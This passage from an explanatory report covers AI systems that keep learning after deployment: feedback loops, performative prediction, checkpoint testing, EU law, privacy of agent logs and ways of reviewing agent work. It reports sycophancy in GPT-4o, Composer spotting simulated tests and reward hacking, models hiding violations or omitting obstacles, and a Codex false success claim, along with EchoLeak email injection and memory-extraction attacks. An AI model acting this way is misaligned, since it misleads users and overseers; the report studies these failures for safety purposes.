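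The researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments do not show how often real users would reward it. The models are also old and small, although the same behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study does establish that an initially safe model can learn such behaviour from ratings alone within a few rounds.

Newer methods try to learn more from each interaction than a rating provides. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the model's original response with what it would have written had it known the user's next message, and trains the model on the difference. Training on real conversations this way improved scores on standard tests without lowering other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require access to the user's computer, which developers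 usually can't observe from their training servers. The method turns written feedback, such as error messages, into general knowledge, trains that knowledge into the model's weights, and redeploys the model to gather more. Both methods make better use of what the user or the computer reported, but they give the model no information about failures that nobody reported.

### Tay and the sycophantic GPT-4o

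Users' behaviour can spoil a deployed system, as happened with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. It is unclear how much the conversations changed the underlying model, so Tay is better evidence about hostile users than about retraining.

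In the second case, the users meant well and the process was much more careful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

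The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

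The episode partly supports Jackson and colleagues, because wider use helped reveal in two days a problem that had gone unnoticed during weeks of preparation. But users in the A/B test had approved of the same model. People may enjoy flattery in a single conversation but object once they see the pattern, so a system that trains on each conversation can reinforce behaviour that users would reject on reflection.

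### When a model changes its own training data

Even honest and well-informed feedback can mislead a model if its own behaviour has shaped that feedback. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the result, the prediction appears to have been right.

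They describe repeated retraining with the rule

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises E[ *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) ], where *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *θ*ₜ stands for the model's weights in round *t*, and *D*(*θ*ₜ) is the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. *Z* is one example from that data, and the loss *ℓ* measures the model's error on it. Each round therefore finds the model that performs best on the data that arose while the previous model was in use.

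Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable model if

*εβ* / *γ* < 1

The three symbols have these meanings:

- *ε* is how strongly the data respond to the model. If the weights move by a distance *d*, the distribution of the data moves by at most *εd*.
- *β* is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope changes as the weights or the data change.
- *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards as the weights change.

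In each round, the distance from the stable model shrinks to at most *εβ*/*γ* of what it was.

Suppose that an assistant has one adjustable setting, the length of its replies, and that each retraining sets it to the average length users currently prefer. Users prefer 6 lines plus half the length they have become used to, so

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = 6 + 0.5*θ*ₜ

The response *ε* is 0.5. If the loss is the squared difference between the preferred length and the actual one, *β* and *γ* are both 2, and *εβ*/*γ* is 0.5. Starting from 4 lines, repeated retraining gives 8, 10, 11 and 11.5 lines, halving the remaining distance to 12 each time.

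If users instead wanted 1.2 extra lines for every line they were used to, the ratio would be 1.2. Replies would grow from 4 lines to 10.8, 19.0 and 28.8, and would never settle.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. At 12 lines, the assistant fits its users' preferences perfectly, but it helped to create those preferences, and further retraining would not reveal this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest loss of any model. This happens in the example when the ratio is between 0.5 and 1, which meets the condition for stability.

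Choosing the model with the lowest loss also has a problem, because a model can reduce its errors by making people more predictable. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of an event depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on an accurate forecast of 77%. A forecast of 90% has the lowest average error, even though it is too high, because it raises the true chance to 80% and makes the event easier to predict.

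The theorem does not guarantee convergence for a model like Composer, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is guaranteed only when all the conditions hold. Cursor also takes a limited step each time instead of finding the best possible weights. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for small steps, but with a stricter limit on *ε*. The theory is most useful for showing that a company should measure how much its users' requests and reactions change when the model does.

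A version of this loop may explain why Kongsilp's agents got worse at some tasks even when they learned only from real successes. Because the agents were already better at airline tasks, about three quarters of the successes they learned from came from those tasks, even though the shop had more than twice as many practice tasks. Composer's range of skills could narrow in the same way if programmers stopped giving it the work it did badly, because the data would no longer include its failures at that work.

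### Testing a model that keeps changing

A company that released a checkpoint every five hours could release 33 versions in a week. If an outside evaluator took two weeks to test one of them, users would have a model 67 versions newer by the time the results arrived. Frequent updates therefore break the link between the model that evaluators tested and the one that people use, a link that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers essential.

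Cursor releases a checkpoint only if it passes a set of automatic tests. The main one, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineers. According to Cursor, the typical task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor also scores code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user. This is a realistic test of coding and quick enough to run on every version.

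A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can still miss a slow decline. Suppose a model passes about 60% of 1,000 test tasks. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the gate can't detect a drop of 0.1 points. If each of the 33 checkpoints in a week were worse than the last by that amount, the total drop would be 3.3 points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed one from several months ago would make the accumulated change easier to see.

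Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Cassano said that Composer could sometimes detect that it was in a simulated environment and then tried tricks to earn a better reward. A pass/fail check made of simulated tasks would be less informative about such a model.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to experts who use the model before launch. People can't review a model thoroughly every five hours. A company that retrains this often could run automatic tests on every checkpoint and have experts examine one version a week, as long as it limits how far the model may change between those reviews.

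### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a fault can reach, but it is less reliable for finding rare faults. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000 sessions. If it does appear, the user still has to recognise and report it.

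Slow consequences are even harder to catch, because the first stage would have had to last three weeks to reveal the broken sales report. A developer could instead keep a random group of users on an older version for several months and compare their results with everyone else's. The newer versions would keep changing during that time, so the comparison would test the whole retraining process rather than any single checkpoint. It would also show whether retraining had changed what users ask for.

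If a fault gets through, the company can restore an earlier checkpoint without finding out which training examples were responsible. But it has to know which version was sound, and that may not be obvious after a gradual decline. It also loses every improvement made since that checkpoint.

Developers who roll back a model also have to fix the training process. If Cursor had restored an older Composer but continued to discard broken tool calls, the model would probably have relearned the same trick within a few cycles.

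### What European law will require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they enter the market or go into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

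The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, amended *Article 113* of the Act to delay the high-risk requirements. Systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that form part of regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how developers can comply.

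Those details matter because the wording leaves many questions open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and gaps in the article's robustness requirements. The provision concerns biased outputs that return as inputs, which fits the bank's loan model well. It is less clear whether it covers a reward hack like Composer's broken tool calls, where the fault lay in the scoring. An ordinary coding assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk in any case.

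Suppose an employer retrains a recruitment system on the job performance of the people it recommended. The employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so the system can keep rejecting good candidates without any evidence of a mistake. To find such mistakes, recruiters could interview a random sample of the rejected applicants and include the results in the next round of training.

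## Privacy and the records a review needs

An employer that interviews a sample of rejected applicants has to keep their details until it can compare the results, but some of those applicants may want their details deleted. Any review that has to wait for consequences creates the same conflict, because it needs records about people, often for months, while data protection law and many customers' contracts favour keeping less data and deleting it sooner.

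### Four records and the people in them

To review the broken sales report, the company needs four kinds of record:

| Record | What it contains in this case | Whose data it may include | What the review can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The request, the files the agent read, its edits and the test results | The developer, and anyone named in the files | See what the agent did |
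| Context at the time | The model version, instructions, memory and code as they stood that day | Colleagues, and people mentioned in memory | Judge the decision by what the agent could have known |
| Later outcome | The complaint, the wrong totals and the repair | The Chicago customer, support staff and shoppers | Learn that anything went wrong |
| Link | The number of the merged change and the files it touched | The developer and the colleague who approved it | Connect the complaint to the right change |

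Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan list such records in more detail in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Investigators may need the model's written reasoning, the output of any safety filters, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. To rerun the incident, they also need the exact model version and settings.

The records that explain a failure are often the most sensitive. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what could happen but left out the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, which investigators would need to work out why the assistant complied. Any of these could contain confidential material.

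Many of the people in these records never used the agent. The shoppers whose purchases appear in the sales data have no relationship with the software company. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, raises the same concern about email and private messages in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). When someone connects an agent to their inbox, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent can read what they send.

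### Late consequences and early deletion

A company can match an effect to a trajectory only if it still has the trajectory when the effect appears. If it deletes every trajectory after *T* days, it can match at most *F*(*T*) of the effects, where *F*(*T*) is the share that appear within *T* days.

Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which an effect that has not yet appeared is equally likely to appear on any given day. With an average delay of *m* days,

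*F*(*T*) = 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*)

The table uses effects that take 60 days on average. It also shows a mixture with the same average, in which half the effects take an average of 10 days and the other half take an average of 110.

| Days kept | Effects matched, exponential delays | Effects matched, mixed delays | Records held, compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 28% | 0.2 times |
| 30 | 39% | 59% | 1 |
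| 90 | 78% | 78% | 3 times |
| 180 | 95% | 90% | 6 times |
| 365 | 99.8% | 98% | 12 times |

In the exponential case, extending retention from 30 to 180 days lets a company match about 2.4 times as many effects, but the company then holds six times as many records that a thief could steal. The mixed case shows that a company can't choose a retention period from the average delay alone. It also needs to know how many effects arrive very late.

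Deleting records early makes it hard to find out how long they need to be kept. If the delays between actions and their effects are exponentially distributed with an average of 60 days, a company that keeps records for 30 days will see an average delay of only about 14 days among the effects it can match, and could easily conclude that 30 days is long enough.

One remedy is to keep a random tenth of trajectories for 180 days and the rest for 30. The company would hold 50% more records than under a 30-day limit and match 45% of effects instead of 39%. More importantly, it could use the sample to estimate how many effects it misses among the other nine tenths.

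The company can also keep each kind of record for a different length of time. Its version history may preserve the agent's edits for years, so an engineer could still trace the broken report to the change after the trajectory was deleted. But the history would not show whether the agent had considered a search and decided against it.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to records about people who are identified or could be. Several of its rules affect reviews:

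- **Purpose limitation.** A company must collect personal data for specific purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Using the customer's complaint to repair the report fits the reason the customer wrote. Using it to train a model for every customer is much harder to justify.
- **Minimisation.** The company may use only the data it needs. A review of how the report handles time zones needs the times of the sales, but not the shoppers' names.
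- **Storage limitation.** The company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general number of days, so a company that wants 180 days should be able to explain why 30 would not be enough. Measured delays would be good evidence.
- **Erasure.** People can ask a company to delete their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, such as records the company needs for a legal claim.

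The company also needs a legal basis, and many companies rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, sets out the three conditions for this basis in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The interest must be legitimate, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The draft covers data that developers collect from websites, but its suggested safeguards would also suit a review. These include filtering data before and after collection and replacing real data with synthetic data.

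Regulators have begun to apply these principles to agents. The most detailed advice on memory is in AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, from Spain's data protection authority. It describes activity logs as a "shadow memory" that exists alongside the memory an agent uses for its work. Logs protect people by making the agent's actions traceable, but they can also turn into surveillance, and the AEPD gives the reuse of logs to adjust language models as an example of a risk. It recommends:

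- separate memories for different purposes, cases and users
- strict deletion periods for each category of data
- pseudonyms in logs
- a way to switch off lasting memory for risky subtasks
- minimal logging inside a shared component, such as a language model that serves several departments, with the content logged separately for each purpose

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. "To improve the agent" could be too broad, since almost any record might help. A company can decide what to keep much more easily if the purpose is specific, such as "to find out whether merged changes caused faults within six months". The ICO published its views in January 2026 as early thinking, not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

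The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries separate from the EU, has also drafted guidelines. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes an August draft, which warns about memory features that keep conversations indefinitely and recommends an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in a system. Without one, a company could delete a complaint from the support desk and overlook a copy in the agent's notes.

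The original 2024 text of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the delays between actions and their effects are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, six months would cover about 95% of effects. But the Act requires logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring, which may contain much less than an agent's full trajectory.

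Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists record-keeping as one of the high-risk obligations, so the delay to December 2027 and August 2028 also applies to record-keeping. Once the obligations take effect, the operator of a recruitment agent will have to keep logs and limit the personal data in them.

### Erasing a record after the agent has learned from it

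If the Chicago customer asks the company to erase their data, the company can delete the complaint and the support conversation, but it also has to consider anything it has made from those records.

The lesson "before changing a field's format, find all the code that reads it" contains nothing about the customer, so the company can keep it. A note that "the owner of the Chicago bicycle shop disputes every invoice" is about an identifiable person even without a name. The company would have to find that note and any later ones based on it, which requires the same record of where each note came from that helps to remove bad lessons.

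Other cases are less clear. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes is not always personal data for every holder. It can depend on whether the holder can realistically identify the person. A lesson may therefore be personal data for a company that can look up who complained, but anonymous for one that receives only the text. Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* reports that the EDPB took the ruling into account in its July 2026 guidelines on anonymisation.

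The AEPD expects companies to design agents' memories from the start to support requests for access, correction and erasure. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* explains that supporting these requests includes tracing personal data in prompts and intermediate results.

Erasing a record can be harmful even if the agent keeps the lesson it drew, because the evidence for that lesson may be lost. Claude corrected its false note about Mount Moon by rereading the transcript, which would have been impossible if someone had deleted the transcript.

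Erasure is much harder after a weight update, because no single entry in the weights corresponds to the complaint. The EDPB concluded in a December 2024 opinion that regulators cannot assume a model is anonymous if its developer trained it on personal data. To remove the complaint's influence, the developer could restore a checkpoint from before the complaint and retrain without it. If the developer updates the model every five hours, as Cursor can, a request that arrives 30 days later comes after 144 updates. The developer could easily exclude the complaint from future training, but that would not change the current model.

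Retraining can also make a model worse at keeping secrets. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) examines models that were trained further on apparently harmless data. A model trained to be more helpful may volunteer whatever it finds in memory, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Removing private details from the training data might not prevent this, because the training changes how the model uses details it gets from elsewhere.

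### What providers keep

In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Records of ordinary mistakes like the broken report would not qualify for the longer period, although the effects of these mistakes may also appear late.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer from the start where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases. The longer initial period is important for effects that take time to appear, since a complaint on day 31 comes too late to extend a 30-day period.

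Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store the customer's data by default. The provider then can't reconstruct a failure from its own records, but the customer still can if it keeps logs. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature that lets Claude keep files between sessions, works with zero data retention because the files stay on the customer's systems.

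Anthropic adds that Claude will usually refuse to write sensitive information in these files. It suggests that customers add stricter filters and delete files left unopened for a long time. Deleting those files would remove many useless notes, but it could also remove a lesson about the year-end accounts a month before the agent next needed it.

Some providers also let people opt out of model training on their data, but people an agent learns about through someone else's inbox may not know there is anything to opt out of. The Data Protection Commission says several companies had planned to train on private messages their agents accessed, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. Its statement concerns training, so it does not settle what an agent may save in the memory it keeps for its user.

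Opt-outs also affect what a model learns. If hospitals and law firms opt out more often than shops, a retrained model will learn less from failures in medicine and law. Its average results could improve while hospitals and law firms see little benefit.

### How much agents leak

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how many stored records an outsider could extract from two agents based on GPT-4o. Both agents reused past requests as examples. One answered clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shopped online. The attacker could only send requests, as any user could, and sent 30 to each agent.

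| Records in memory | Extracted from the health agent | Extracted from the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 (62%) | 18 (36%) |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 26 (13%) |
| 500 | 59 (12%) | 34 (7%) |

A larger memory leaked more records but a smaller share of them, because each request exposed at most three or four. Deleting old records therefore gives limited protection. Cutting the health agent's memory by 90%, from 500 records to 50, would reduce the number leaked by only about half. Changing how the agent searched for similar requests also helped, reducing the number leaked from 50 to 20 when the memory held 200 records.

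The attack works only if the agent shows one user's records to another. Production systems usually block this route by giving each user a separate memory. But separate memories don't protect a user whose own agent connects to a malicious outside tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which extracted 80% of a user's records when the attacker could trigger it any number of times, and 47% with 20 triggers.

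An agent can also disclose memories without any attack. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each. Models with all of a person's details in memory wrote messages for that person, such as a bank loan application. For each task, some details were necessary and others were inappropriate to share. The researchers ran every task five times and counted a detail as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

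| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details shared, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it left out more than half of what the recipient needed. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. Small risks add up this way. A detail with a 1% chance of appearing in each of 40 independent messages has a 33% chance of appearing at least once.

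The models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial details but leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because models tended to share either everything or nothing.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A language model also decided which details were inappropriate, though Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

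*Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, investigates one possible remedy, sorting the same memories into separate subjects. Separating memories by customer makes reviews less useful, however, because if the lesson from the broken report stays in the Chicago customer's memory, the agent can make the same mistake for every other customer. The company needs a way to move the general rule into a shared memory without the customer's details.

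### What each remedy costs the review

| Remedy | What the company can still use | What the review loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The trajectory and complaint with personal details removed | Any removed detail that turns out to explain the fault |
| Lessons without names | The rule for future work | The evidence for the rule |
| Aggregate statistics | How often each kind of change leads to a complaint | The cause of any particular failure |
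| Local storage | Full records, but only on each customer's systems | Patterns that appear only across customers |
| Differential privacy | Totals with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about anyone | Rare failures |

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about whether any one person's data was included. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. For a procedure *M* and any set of possible results *S*, differential privacy requires

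P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. Suppose a company has traced 20 defects to its agent, each from a different customer, and wants to publish the count. With the standard method for counts and an *ε* of 1, the published number will be within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time. With an *ε* of 0.1, the margin is about 30, which makes the number useless.

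Even with the weaker setting, nobody could reliably tell from the published number whether the Chicago customer had complained, because that complaint only raises the true number from 19 to 20, well within the margin of 3. This seriously limits reviews, since one failure with a clear cause can be enough to justify a lesson. Differential privacy is better suited to measuring how often an agent fails than to finding out why.

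The choice of details to remove can matter as much as the method. Suppose the agent's first note about the broken report reads:

> Ruth Kessler of Kessler Cycles in Chicago complained that $4,210 of sales from the evening of 31 May appeared in June. The month-end report still read stored times as local. Before changing a field's format, find all the code that reads it.

A program that removes names, places, dates and amounts might produce this:

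> A customer complained that some sales appeared in the wrong month. The month-end report still treated stored times as local time. Before changing a field's format, find all the code that reads it.

The rule and the cause survive, but an engineer who wants to test the repair no longer knows which sales to try. A more careful version keeps the facts that produced the fault:

The month-end report for a shop five hours behind universal time put sales from the last evening of the month into the next month, because it still read stored times as local after they had changed to universal time. It's best to find all the code that reads a field before changing the field's format.

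From this, an engineer can work out that a sale at 8 p.m. on 31 May would expose the fault. The engineer can also predict the opposite error in Tokyo. Tokyo is nine hours ahead of universal time, so sales there before 9 a.m. on the first of the month would move into the previous month. The shortest version, with only the final sentence, would still help the agent with its next change, but an engineer couldn't use it to test this one.

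The careful version may still identify the customer if the company has only one shop in that time zone. The engineer could avoid this by adding a test with an invented shop and sale at 8 p.m. on the last day of the month. The test would catch the same fault if it returned, and the company could keep it after deleting the complaint.

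## Who should do the review, and what it may change

Once the company has matched the Chicago complaint to the agent's trajectory, someone has to read the two together and work out what went wrong. The coding agent, a different model or a person could do this, and each is likely to miss different things. The company also has to decide what the review may change. Telling a developer that a report is broken carries little risk, but retraining a model on the same conclusion is riskier because it changes the model for every user.

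### The agent's account of its own work

While the session is open, the agent is well placed to explain its work because its context contains the files it read, the options it considered and the checks it skipped. It loses most of this advantage when the session ends. If the same model reviews the change three weeks later, it has to rely on the trajectory like any other reviewer.

An agent with all the details may still leave some out of its review. Training usually rewards a model for answers that look good, and admitting a shortcut makes an answer look worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for removing this penalty. After answering, the model writes a confession listing any instructions it broke and shortcuts it took. OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary on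 the DeepLearning.AI website.

The training program scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. The researchers, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, not just those with a violation. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

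A model can also confess only to faults it recognises. The coding agent made the change the developer asked for and passed the tests, so an honest confession on the day of the merge would not have mentioned the month-end report. At best, the agent could have said that it had not searched for other code that reads the field, which would still have been a useful warning.

Newer models can be less forthcoming than older ones in some respects. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two other tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary has no reason to look for a missing file that the summary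 doesn't mention.

Models also tend to judge their own actions too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes tests in which models checked coding and tool-use actions. They missed risky or incorrect actions more often when they had just produced the action in the same conversation than when it appeared as a user's submission in a new one. Telling a model that an action was its own was not enough to cause this effect. A company can therefore reduce the bias simply by starting the review in a new session.

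Reviewing in a new session may not completely remove an agent's bias towards its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly.

### A separate model as the reviewer

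Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as reviewers of software work. The reviewers had to find important decisions that a user should check, and point to the evidence. There were 100 cases of each of three kinds:

- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted several rules from a program's specification. The reviewer had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text no longer covered.
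- **Silent changes.** The researchers made five changes to a program that contradicted its documentation but passed all its existing tests. The reviewer had to find them.
- **Real sessions.** The reviewer read a real user's session with a coding agent, up to the point just before the user objected to something. It had to name the decision that most needed the user's attention.

Each model worked once from the original material and once from a version that an ordinary program had organised. In the sessions, this program grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it. In the code, it linked related pieces and placed them beside the matching parts of the specification. Every item kept a reference to its source. Two other language models graded the answers, and these are their average scores, where 1 is perfect:

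| Reviewer | Silent changes located, original | Silent changes located, organised | Decision named in real sessions, original | Decision named in real sessions, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
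| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Organising the evidence usually helped, but no model scored much above 0.5 on the real sessions. Long sessions were harder. When three of the models worked from the original records, the share of their answers that cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

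Better search would not have fixed the remaining errors in the real sessions. Sun and colleagues examined 55 to 59 failed sessions for each of three models that had used the organised records. In every case, the text the model had read contained the relevant events, but the model named the wrong decision or described the right one incompletely.

In these tests, the reviewers were told that there was something to find. In a separate test, they had to decide whether a session contained anything worth raising. Half of the 100 real sessions did. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of those and 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its warnings were weak evidence that a session contained anything worth raising.

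False alarms matter more when problems are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a decision the user should check. At GLM-5.3's rates, the reviewer would flag 27 of those and 152 of the other 950, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. A company could still gain from reading the 179 flagged sessions instead of all 1,000, if it accepted missing 23 of the 50.

The real sessions all came from users who had objected, so they don't show how well a model finds faults the user didn't notice. The silent changes are closer to the broken sales report in that respect, because no tests failed.

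Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex. Before the agent could finish certain tasks, it had to inspect the relevant code and records and write an assessment. The agent was still reviewing itself, but it could not rely on its own summary. In one of five trial tasks, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service worked because four checks had passed. During the review, Codex found that the checks had reused a stored response and that it had never contacted the service, so it corrected the claim.

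The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, and they chose tasks with problems that the review was meant to find. The trials therefore illustrate the review but don't measure how much it helps. They do suggest that a reviewer's access to evidence matters as well as its independence.

### Reviews by people

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the Army's method for a person who has to decide when to rely on an AI system. A facilitator first explains the rules and the system's objective. The assessor then answers the same questions about every few decisions:

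1. What should happen next?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen?
4. Would you let the AI make this decision for you, and what would you change?

At the end, the assessor sums up what went well, what didn't, and what the AI could do differently. Unlike the Army's review, which helps a team improve its own work, this one helps an outsider judge an AI. It should also be less prone to hindsight bias than most reviews, because assessors say what should happen before they know the result.

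Eleven students used the method to assess an AI player in a strategy game. Many said it organised their thinking, but the study had no comparison group. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 65 people to work with or without the method. The participants knew such games but had never taken a class in AI. Everyone saw the same game and the same diagram of how the AI player had chosen its moves. The diagram contained ten known faults, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to see.

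| Average per person | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 18% | 12% |

On average, people who used the method found roughly three times the share of faults that people without it found. The study's description of them as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault is based on a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. They also spent more time on the task and had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the questions.

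Even with the method, people missed more than three quarters of the faults in a two-hour session. The AI player was also easier to inspect than a language model, because the diagram showed the calculation behind each move. Ezell and colleagues point out that a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

People can review much more if software prepares the cases for them. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a system from Google Cloud that checks an agent's decisions against a written rule book and lets an expert correct them. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects an invoice. The expert explains the mistake in plain language, and a language model turns the explanation into a rule with exact conditions. The program then tests the rule in three ways:

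1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It confirms that the rule applies to the invoice in question.
3. It runs the conditions on a sample of past cases to find any others that the rule would affect by mistake.

If a rule fails, the model revises it, up to three times. The expert then decides whether to approve the rule and gets a warning if it still affects the wrong cases. The program backs up all the rules before it adds a new one, and anyone with permission can switch a rule off later. The agent stays the same because the rules correct its output afterwards. The original output remains on file.

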